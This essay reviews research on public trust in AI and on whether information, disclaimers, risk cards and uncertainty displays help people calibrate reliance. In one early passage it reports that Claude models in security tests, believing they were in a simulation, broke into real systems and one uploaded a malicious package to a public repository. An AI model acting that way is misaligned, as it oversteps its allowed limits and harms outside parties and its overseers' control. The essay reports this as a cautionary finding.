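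Experts are just as divided about losing control of AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey is old for such a fast-moving field, and its figures are judgements about something that has never happened, so they can't measure risk the way crashes per mile do for taxis. But they do show that members of the public who worry about loss of control share that worry with many specialists.

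Smaller failures of control have already happened. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

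The four incidents show that a model can attack real companies during a test, so public worry has some basis. They don't show how much fear is warranted, partly because we can't calculate how often such incidents happen without the number of comparable tests, just as we can't calculate Cruise's crash rate from its 50 crashes without the miles driven. A break-in during a misconfigured test is also far less serious than a catastrophe. This evidence doesn't justify being certain about whether AI will escape human control.

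### Trust that comes with more awareness of risk

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a study of Chinese adults, found that trust and perceived risk sometimes rise together, whereas campaigns against unnecessary fear usually assume that they move in opposite directions. Interviewers visited households across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025 and obtained 10,294 valid responses. They asked people how far they accepted eleven uses of AI, from household robots to autonomous vehicles, and what benefits and risks they saw in AI. They also measured four forms of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to trust it, and beliefs in its competence, benevolence and integrity.

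All four forms of trust were associated with seeing more benefits, but their links with perceived risk differed. People who were readier to trust automated technology in general saw slightly more risk (a coefficient of 0.07), while people who believed that it was benevolent saw less (−0.20). Belief in its competence or integrity was not significantly linked to perceived risk in the main analysis. People who saw more risk were slightly more accepting of AI. People who rated their own AI literacy higher saw more benefits and more risks.

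The researchers call this combination "vigilant trust". They suggest that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to it, and so notice more of its risks and benefits. That is plausible, but a survey taken at a single time can't show which attitude came first. The combination could also reflect how the questions were asked. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about trust and risk, and people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both. The main analysis covers only 6,617 people because the researchers excluded those who answered "do not know" to key questions. The excluded group was more than a third of the sample and probably included many of the people who knew least about AI.

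The survey didn't compare respondents' perceived risk with actual risk, so it can't show whether vigilant respondents judged risk more accurately than the rest. But it does give a reason to be cautious about treating a fall in perceived risk as progress. The belief that automated technology is benevolent was associated with the largest reduction in perceived risk, and people who see little danger because they think a machine means well may be less afraid than they should be.

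## Does general information about AI's benefits and risks change public attitudes?

Reading a page or two about AI's benefits or dangers usually changes people's opinions modestly, for at least a few days. Researchers have found this with expert comments, news-style articles and descriptions of government services. They have rarely checked whether the new opinions are more accurate. Most of their texts also gave only one side, which can make readers' opinions less accurate as easily as more accurate.

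### How people might respond to news about a technology

The hope behind public information is that people learn from evidence. Benefits claimants should come to favour an AI program more if they read that it judges claims accurately, and less if they read that it is biased, whatever they thought of it before.

But people may take welcome evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest, a tendency called biased assimilation. Kahan, Braman and colleagues studied it in 2009 using nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, which most Americans then knew little about. People with different cultural outlooks held similar views when given no information, but disagreed after reading the same balanced account of benefits and risks. Those who favoured free markets and established authority mostly saw benefits, while those who favoured equality and collective welfare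 mostly saw risks. If people respond to information about AI in the same way, an honest public account of it could increase disagreement without making anyone's views more accurate.

People may instead judge a technology by their overall feeling about it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) told people about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, about which they had learned nothing. This is a mistake, because a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. In the same way, a ministry that advertised how much time AI saves might make citizens less worried about AI's errors.

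Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He asked students how hypothetical news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and they said bad news would change it more than good news. One reason he gave is that an accident is a definite event, whereas safe operation mostly consists of nothing happening. Another is that people find sources of bad news more believable. If he is right, equal amounts of good and bad news will leave trust lower than before.

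### Expert comments, and opinions several days later

The political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested several of these ideas in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They first asked American workers how much they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human to make public decisions, such as who gets parole or where to send police patrols. A few days later, they paid the workers to rate the tone of eight expert comments.

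Seven of the eight comments were favourable to AI for some workers and unfavourable for others, while a comparison group rated predictions about fashion. Four to seven days after the task, what looked like a different employer surveyed the workers again, and 1,502 answered. The disguise was useful because people who know what a researcher is studying may give the answers they think the researcher wants.

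Support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher among workers who had read favourable comments than among those who had read about fashion. Among those who had read unfavourable comments, it was 8 points lower. Opinions also shifted on allocating food stamps and placing homeless shelters, but barely moved on parole and restraining orders. The average effect across all the decisions was small, so the shifts on enforcement were larger than usual.

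These results fit poorly with biased assimilation. Workers who began as sceptics became more supportive after reading favourable comments, and initial supporters became less supportive after reading unfavourable ones. Unfavourable comments had little effect on people who were already sceptical, although people seeking support for their existing views would be expected to embrace them. But readers had less opportunity for biased assimilation here than in the nanotechnology study. Someone who reads seven comments on one side and one on the other has little to choose from, while a balanced text offers everyone something to agree with.

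Margalit and Raviv could rule out the simplest emotional explanation, that reading something cheerful puts people in a generous mood. The tone of the fashion comments made no difference, and comments about AI did not affect opinions on unrelated policies such as background checks for gun buyers. Workers may still have come to feel more or less positive about AI in particular. The researchers could not distinguish this change in feeling from learning because they measured support for using AI, not separate beliefs about its risks and benefits.

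What the workers found persuasive suggests some learning. Among those who read favourable comments, 26% chose the one about AI's accuracy and 21% the one about safer workplaces. Only 7% mentioned the argument that AI might judge more consistently than people, whose emotions or tiredness can influence them. The unfavourable comments chosen most often concerned racial discrimination and the use of aggregate data to judge individuals.

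Favourable comments had the stronger effect, contrary to Slovic's claim, but the result isn't decisive. The difference between 12 and 8 points could well be due to chance, and most workers opposed AI in these roles to begin with, so opinion had more room to rise than to fall. Slovic was also writing about events, such as an accident or a cover-up, whereas these comments were experts' opinions about what AI might do.

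The same experiment tested whether personal experience changes attitudes to AI. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and told others that a named employee had. Some workers got the better-paid task they wanted and some didn't. Working under an algorithm had no detectable effect on support for AI in public policy, even among people whom the algorithm had supposedly turned down. It did make workers less satisfied and less diligent, which suggests they had noticed who chose their task. The lack of effect on policy support adds to the doubt about whether riding in a driverless car is what makes people more comfortable with it. But approving of an algorithm that allocates food stamps is very different from being comfortable in a driverless taxi, and a worker might reasonably see no connection between a hiring decision and either of them.

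Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which was then about three months old. Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions about AI in policy. People with vague opinions are easier to persuade, so the same eight comments might have less effect today, when many readers have used AI for years and heard politicians argue about it.

### Does bad news weigh more than good?

For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 people in the UK to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail. Each person read one description of each service. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, and others had an AI system that worked faster, cost less or decided more consistently. The rest had the same AI system with the same benefits, plus one of three problems: the government had come to depend on it, citizens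 could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could find out how it reached them. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that control over important decisions was being lost.

| Description of the service | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
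|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits, plus dependence on AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, plus decisions that are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, plus decisions that nobody can explain | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point. Adding a problem lowered it by about a full point, leaving it half a point below the level for human officials. The bad news was stronger than the good news, which may explain why this result looks like Slovic's asymmetry. The benefits were quicker refunds and lower costs. The descriptions of the problems were longer and used emotive language about failures that had already happened. In one version the tax office is "at the mercy of the AI system", and in another it has become a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The description of human officials also emphasised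 their delays and mistakes, which probably made the AI look better by comparison.

Wuttke and colleagues report that the effects held across all three services. This is true for the sense of lost control after reading about a problem, but the trust results are weaker for welfare. The falls in trust there, 0.24 points for dependence and 0.20 points for decisions that are hard to challenge, were not statistically significant.

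Information about the benefits also increased people's sense of lost control, by 0.36 points. This counts against a simple version of the affect heuristic, in which good news should have improved all attitudes at once. People seem to have thought both that an AI tax office would work better and that it would leave them with less say. Similarly, in the Chinese household survey, people who rated their own AI literacy higher saw both more benefits and more risks.

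It is less clear whether people were rating a real government or an imagined one. The researchers asked them to imagine their country working in a certain way and then asked whether "in this country" the government could be trusted. It was sensible to trust the imagined government less when nobody could correct its mistakes, but not to trust the actual British government less because of an invented tax office.

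Real claims about AI had more complicated effects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about how AI can save energy, one about how much energy it consumes, or nothing to read. The table shows how far each text shifted answers compared with reading nothing. Most answers were on scales from −100 to 100.

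| What people were asked | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Their own future use of AI | −0.6 (could be chance) | −9.3 |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Choosing an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3 (could be chance) |

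Bad news had the larger effect on beliefs about the environment, and it also changed what people thought about AI's effect on humanity, which the text was not about. Good news had the larger effect on subsidies and thermostats. Brodeur and colleagues suggest a likely reason: the positive text was mainly about energy use in buildings and the negative one about AI in general. Each text may have had the most effect on the questions closest to its subject. If so, the table provides little evidence about whether good or bad news is inherently stronger.

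Some of the spillover looks like the affect heuristic. People who had read about AI saving energy in buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although saving energy in buildings is no evidence that a chatbot is worth the money. The researchers think consumers group very different products together as "AI". This is a problem for calibration, because accurate information about one kind of system can change trust in another kind that it doesn't describe.

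Warnings about one AI risk do not seem to drive out concern about others. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether dramatic warnings about AI destroying humanity would make people care less about the harm it does now. Concern about present harm stayed high, according to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". This evidence suggests that a government can publish information about distant risks without distracting people from immediate ones, but it doesn't show how much concern either kind of risk deserves.

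### Does news about AI make people trust it less?

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a widely read experiment that seems to show that learning about AI reduces trust. In spring 2024, 1,491 Americans from a nationally representative panel read three short excerpts from news and science websites, about language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half read about AI in each field, while the others read about research that didn't involve AI. After each excerpt, they rated how much they agreed that they trusted the advance "based on the information provided".

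People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, concludes that people tend to mistrust AI when they read about it, even though news coverage is mostly neutral.

The experiment can't show that reading had this effect, because everyone read something and nobody rated their trust in the AI systems beforehand. It shows only that people gave different ratings to different things. For language, the AI group read about the models behind ChatGPT, and the comparison group read that babies learn language through rhythm. For relationships, the AI group read about Replika, a chatbot companion app, and the comparison group read about the brain chemistry of love.

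People who rely on a chatbot for affection can get hurt, but it is hard to see how a fact about oxytocin could hurt them, so rating the fact higher is not a sign of prejudice against AI. The fairest comparison is in medicine, between an algorithm that detects signs of cervical cancer in images and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer that had not reached human trials. The gap in ratings was smallest there, and it came almost entirely from women, who rated the AI advance about 0.35 standard deviations lower than the treatment. Men rated the two almost the same.

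Nikolova and Angrisani found that four feelings and beliefs (fear, excitement, perceived benefit to humanity and a sense of understanding the advance) together accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in language. Fear mattered most in language, excitement in medicine and perceived benefit in relationships. A sense of understanding the advance mattered little in any field and hardly at all in medicine, which counts against the idea that explanations alone will win trust. But the researchers did not vary these feelings independently, and people who distrust an advance for another reason may feel less excited about it as a result.

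To narrow the gap between perceived and actual risk, Brookings recommends communication that stresses transparency, social benefits and realistic expectations. This may be good advice, but the experiment didn't compare ways of communicating or measure actual risk. Stressing benefits would narrow the gap only for people who underestimate them.

### Wording, pictures and messengers

The overall storyline of a text about AI affects how much readers support the technology. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 article in the journal *Science Communication*, reports an experiment in a nationally representative US survey. People who read about AI as a source of social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box of irreversible troubles. Pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film robots did not influence opinion. The difference between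 the two storylines doesn't by itself show whether the first made readers hopeful or the second made them afraid.

Small choices of wording seem to matter less. Many critics object to saying that AI "thinks" or "decides" because they expect this to make readers overestimate it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, described either in human terms or as machinery. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

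The human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two rival hypotheses, so this is evidence that any immediate effect is small, not just a failure to find one. By contrast, a separate group of only 97 people changed their views substantially after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, so the results apply to people who read attentively. They also point out that years of exposure to human-like language could have an effect that one sitting does not.

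A text's claims about AI generally seem to matter more than its vocabulary, but wording also had an effect in a preregistered German experiment. The 862 participants each read a news-style article about AI. An emphasis on progress raised their trust compared with an emphasis on risk, and machine-like wording raised it further.

Who the information comes from has made little difference so far. Brodeur and colleagues attributed each text to a scientist for some readers and to a news outlet for others. The positive text improved beliefs about AI's environmental effect by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 20.7 when attributed to a news outlet. The negative text lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. Out of many comparisons, only one (a preference for AI-enabled fridges) showed a statistically significant difference between messengers, and chance alone would produce about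 one such result.

This does not mean that people will believe any source. The news outlet in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had much the same authority behind them. Neither source was selling anything, whereas a companion robot's manufacturer is, so the pessimistic relative who distrusts the manufacturer has a better reason to discount its report than these readers had.

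*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment from April 2026 that covers more of the relevant messengers. In it, 635 adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a risk of AI. The post came from an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science commentator, and the risk was either visible or invisible. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after seeing the post. They also rated the credibility of the information and their fear of AI.

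Zhang published the data and described the design but not the findings. The study can show whether people are more likely to believe a company that admits a risk than a government that announces one, which would help in deciding who should publish assessments. But it had only about 106 people for each messenger, so a comparison of two messengers could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. And because every post was about a risk, the study can't show whom people believe when the news is good.

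### Why a change of opinion is not a gain in accuracy

In the environmental experiment, people who read nothing rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average, on the scale from −100 to 100. Adding the estimated effects of the texts puts the average at about 29 after the positive text and −21 after the negative one. The two groups of readers ended up about 50 points apart, although they came from the same population.

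If AI's true net effect has a position on the scale, the two texts can't both have made the average reader's attitude more accurate. If that position is above 8.5, the negative text moved the average away from it, and if it is below 8.5, the positive text did. If it is between about −6 and 19, both texts left the average further from the truth than reading nothing would have. A researcher who asked only whether information changes attitudes would still count both texts as successes.

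This can happen even if every sentence in both texts is true. AI does help to run buildings efficiently, and training large models does use a lot of electricity. A one-sided text misleads by what it leaves out, and readers can't easily tell how much that is. The more they believe the text, the more it misleads them, as with an exaggerated report on the companion robot.

Brodeur and colleagues did find one possible improvement. Both texts, from either messenger, lowered people's ratings of how informed they were about AI and the environment by 3.7 to 5.3 points. Perhaps a few facts made them realise how little they had known. Becoming less sure of a poorly founded opinion improves calibration in a sense, but the researchers did not test anyone's knowledge, so people's original ratings may have been accurate.

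A few researchers have studied understanding more directly. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to explain social issues, reports an experiment in which people defined AI before and after reading a definition of it. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to describe it as sentient or conscious. These definitions improved people's knowledge of AI but didn't show them how far to trust a particular program.

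For the largest risks, there may be nothing to check opinions against. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a Harvard lecture event, who estimated the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. After the event, their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they were more likely to call the risk a global priority. The poll had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to resemble the public, so it is weak evidence about how a general audience would react.

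### Balanced information and longer follow-up

A better test would tell people about both the benefits and the risks. The UK descriptions of AI with a problem come closest because they included both, but the researchers wrote them to see whether the problem would outweigh the benefits, not to describe any real service fairly. They also measured trust right after people read the descriptions.

Giving benefits and risks equal space is misleading if the evidence is lopsided. A leaflet on driverless taxis with one paragraph on the crashes they cause and another on the crashes they avoid would make their safety seem an open question, although Waymo's taxis have a much better record than human drivers in the same places. A fair leaflet would give the crash rates for the taxis and for human drivers, and name the company and the places. A fair text on job losses would have to report that experts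 disagree.

The nanotechnology study is the main reason not to assume that such a text would work. Its readers polarised after reading a balanced account, and none of the AI experiments here tests for that effect as rigorously. Margalit and Raviv suspect that people were open to evidence about AI partly because the political parties had not yet taken sides, and warn that this openness may not last. Researchers could test for polarisation by giving a balanced text to people who start with opposite views and checking whether their estimates of something measurable, such as a crash rate, move closer together and closer to the true figure.

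Longer follow-up matters because public information has to work when people make a decision, which may be months after they read it. A measurement after 4 to 7 days can show that an effect doesn't disappear overnight, but not that it lasts for months. If the 12-point increase in support for AI-directed enforcement halved every week, it would be less than one point after four weeks. People who read a government leaflet also keep seeing other news, which may cancel or reinforce its effect. A lasting effect is not always desirable, either. The expert comments in that experiment dated from 2018, and what they implied about AI's abilities was badly out of date by 2026.

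Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial in June 2026 with some of the missing features. They planned to show 1,500 people an educational video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics topic. A comprehension check follows the video, and one outcome is whether people sign up to learn new skills, which is closer to real behaviour than an opinion. But no one will see both the replacement and productivity videos, and the expectations and policy preferences being measured can't be scored against a true figure.

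## Do warnings about a particular system's limits help people judge when to rely on it?

Warnings about a particular system often make people trust it less, but they rarely help people tell its good advice from its bad advice. The most promising warnings appear next to a decision and give the system's error rate for that kind of case. Even these help only people who can find a better answer than the system's.

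### Threat, efficacy and mental models

Researchers studied warnings about hazards such as smoking for decades before chatbots existed. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model, in which people who receive a warning first judge how serious the harm is and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems real, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who feel able to respond try to control the danger, while those who feel helpless try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they included information about how to respond.

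Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the notice under its answer reads "AI can make mistakes". She learns that the answer could be wrong, but not how likely or serious a mistake would be, or what to do about it. A notice that read "Ask a pharmacist before combining medicines" would give her something she could do in five minutes.

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues developed the mental-models approach, which is based on the idea that a warning also has to address how people think the hazard works. Researchers using it interview members of the public, compare their beliefs with an expert account, and write about the differences that affect decisions. In some early work on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently, which would make repairs pointless.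 They needed to know that radon decays within days more than another fact about lung cancer.

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will take a precise reference as a sign that it found the article. If she knows that it produces likely sequences of words, she can see why a reference might look perfect but not exist. On this approach, explaining the cause of a risk is worthwhile when it changes what the reader does.

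Warning people about chatbots is harder than warning them about cigarettes. A warning about smoking implies that the reader should quit. But people decide whether to rely on a chatbot one task at a time, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so a general warning doesn't imply any particular action.

### The usual disclaimer

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people received wrong answers from AI. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, interventions that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific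 AI-generated false claims.

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. In Spearing's study, warnings seem to have changed only whether participants doubted the answers. Most studies measure only whether people act on an answer, so when a warning doesn't work, researchers usually can't tell at which step it failed.

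A slightly longer disclaimer did better in one experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 US adults answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw a language model's advice, which was good or bad about equally often, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the AI might not know the full context.

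On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. The reminder was the only one of three interventions that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed. The other two, highlighting uncertain words and hinting at the answer without stating it, mostly made people follow less of both. On the jar questions, the reminder made people move less towards the AI's estimate but did not help them tell good estimates from bad ones.

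One possible reason is that people could act on the reminder only in the logic task. They could check the AI's reasoning against the written argument, but they couldn't count jellybeans hidden behind others. This could also explain why ChatGPT's standard notice failed, since it describes a threat without recommending an action. But the experiments differed in many other ways. The benefit in the logic task was also modest: each person answered only two logic questions, and the reminder did not significantly increase the number of correct final answers. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

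### Cards that describe the risks of health chatbots

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a much fuller warning would work better. Of 500 US adults, 116 saw only the usual "AI can make mistakes" notice at the bottom of a simulated chatbot, while the other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad chatbot answer about health and explained what was wrong with it. In one example, a person who mentions planning a family with a "partner" gets advice for "you and your husband".

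The researchers gave some people cards about general risks of language models, and others cards about risks specific to health. In each group, some also read cards about the causes of these risks, for instance that a model generates probable text and often can't trace its sources. Everyone then read the same five conversations with a chatbot, about a pre-diabetes result, low mood, loneliness in a new city, an arthritic knee and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in chatbots for health information, their comfort with using a chatbot or a search engine for each kind of task, and their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot.

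Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the notice and 2.73 among those who saw any of the cards. The table shows how much the cards changed each outcome, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the cards |
|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | −0.45 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | −0.14 (could be chance) |
| Preference for a chatbot over search: medical questions | −0.29 |
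| Living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 (borderline) |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| Companionship | −0.07 (could be chance) |

Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones, even though the examples on both sets were about health. Explaining the causes seemed to lower trust too, by 0.21, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither feature raised people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, though the researchers had predicted that both would.

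Companionship was the only task for which people preferred a chatbot to a search engine, and they did so with or without the cards. This makes sense, since a list of web pages can't hold a conversation. The cards may also have warned about the wrong risk, because a lonely person who wants somebody to talk to may not care much whether the chatbot gets facts right. The researchers didn't test directly whether the cards had a smaller effect on companionship than on medical questions, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be similar.

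In written comments, many people said they would be more careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Some inferred more than the cards contained. One person concluded from an example about privacy that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. The cards emphasized threats but gave people little help in dealing with them, because they listed risks without recommending a response to each one. Advice might have made people more confident that they could handle the risks, but Zhou and colleagues did not test a version that included it.

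### Who responded to the cards

The cards lowered trust less among people who knew more about AI. Before the experiment, participants answered two test questions about language models, and the average score was 1.08 out of 2. With each additional right answer, the fall in trust was 0.31 points smaller. If the average fall of 0.40 applies to someone with an average score, the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong and about 0.1 points among those who got both right.

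Confidence followed a similar pattern. The same calculation suggests that the cards lowered it by about 0.6 points among people who got both questions wrong and raised it by about 0.3 points among those who got both right. These opposite changes partly cancel out in the overall average. Zhou and colleagues think people need some knowledge of AI before they can use a list of risks to make a decision.

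People who enjoy analytical thinking less also lost confidence after reading the cards. The evidence for this is weaker than for the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.019 against p = 0.001), and the researchers ran at least ten such tests, so the result could well be due to chance. So could the link between knowledge and the fall in trust (p = 0.033).

Losing confidence may be an improvement if the confidence was unjustified. Among people who saw only the standard notice, those with the lowest scores were the most confident in deciding when to use a chatbot, but we can't tell from self-ratings whether their confidence was justified.

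### Did the cards correct over-trust?

Zhou and colleagues say the cards correct over-trust. They argue that people with the least understanding of chatbots trusted them most, and that the cards brought those people's trust closer to that of better-informed participants.

That would be a correction if the better-informed participants had about the right amount of trust, but nobody checked whether they did. The researchers used real ChatGPT answers in the five conversations but did not have clinicians rate the answers. One answer, about pre-diabetes, explains the term and suggests discussing the result with a doctor. Someone who trusts that answer less after reading the cards may have moved further from the right level of trust.

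Some of the link between ignorance about AI and trust in it also comes from the knowledge test itself. One of the test's two questions asks how to treat information from a chatbot when working on an assignment, and one wrong option is that the chatbot's answers are always more trustworthy than anything on the internet. People who trust chatbots a great deal are more likely to choose that option, which lowers their knowledge score. In a UK experiment on skin cancer software, scores on a different AI knowledge test did not significantly predict people's trust, although their general readiness to trust AI did.

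The cards also described only failures, with no indication of how often each happens. Some people noticed this, and one wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used." The cards were as unrepresentative as the newspaper reports of driverless taxi crashes, and anyone who thought the failures were typical would trust chatbots too little.

The cards may still have done some good. One participant said they had thought some of the example answers were fine until they read the card's explanation of the problem, which suggests that people can learn to spot errors from such material. The shift towards using search for medical questions could also be sensible, depending on which web pages people would read. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people's reliance became more appropriate.

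### Describing a model's weaknesses before people use it

The skin cancer experiment in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with known performance. In it, 418 UK adults judged a program that estimates whether a skin lesion is melanoma. Each person saw 15 cases, each with a picture of the lesion, a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the program was with such images, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. People rated how far they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be.

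Five groups received different introductions to the program. One group got little information and no examples. Three others saw high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The last group also saw one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the program's result.

The people who saw this demonstration trusted the program's predictions *more* than those who got little information, by about six points on a 100-point scale. Admitting a weakness may have made the program's makers seem honest, or the extra examples may have been reassuring. The second explanation is at least as likely, because people who saw the same kinds of examples without the demonstration gave similar ratings, so the demonstration itself had no detectable effect.

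Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust ratings and accuracy estimates with six measures of the program's performance, such as its overall accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. The gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the group that saw the demonstration and the low-information group on three measures, and the gap between estimated accuracy and performance differed on four. This evidence about calibration is mixed, and it doesn't show whether people could tell good predictions from bad ones, because the analysis averaged each person's ratings over all 15 cases.

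The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance, and the introduction only another 3%. But the program performed better on some sets than on others, so this distance would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. The cases and the introduction explained almost equal shares of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, 6.4% and 5.4%.

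People's calibration did not improve as they worked through the cases. This is not surprising, since they never learned which predictions were correct.

### Displaying the model's uncertainty

A system could instead show the uncertainty of each answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 US adults, nearly all graduates. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on each uncertain word. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

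| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighting on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent without help. None of the displays significantly improved this ability or the number of correct answers. Word-by-word highlighting made people agree with the model about six percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong.

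Showing scores for each reasoning step led people to check answers less. They followed links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. The researchers suggest that people treated the scores as a substitute for checking. But they were about as accurate as those who checked more, so the additional checking doesn't seem to have helped much. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. Telling people to verify an answer is of little use if they can't judge what they find.

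The result may be due more to poor confidence scores than to displaying uncertainty in itself. The researchers used the model's own estimates without correcting them, and such estimates are often overconfident. Displaying uncertainty can't help much if the scores are equally high for right and wrong answers. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, wording that matched the model's internal confidence did help people.

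Making the model wrong half the time also affects which display looks best. If the model had been right 95% of the time and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, they would have answered about 81% of questions correctly without uncertainty information and 86% with word highlighting. They would have reached 95% by agreeing every time. With a model that good, a display that makes people more cautious in general is likely to lower their accuracy.

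### Warnings that people can act on

The best evidence for more specific warnings comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). In this study, 225 people each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items, either alone or with advice that supposedly came from an AI with 90% accuracy. The researchers set the advice to be right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but on only three of the ten from two difficult groups, such as very short reviews or similar woodpeckers. Some people also saw a short note whenever a difficult item appeared, for instance that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item.

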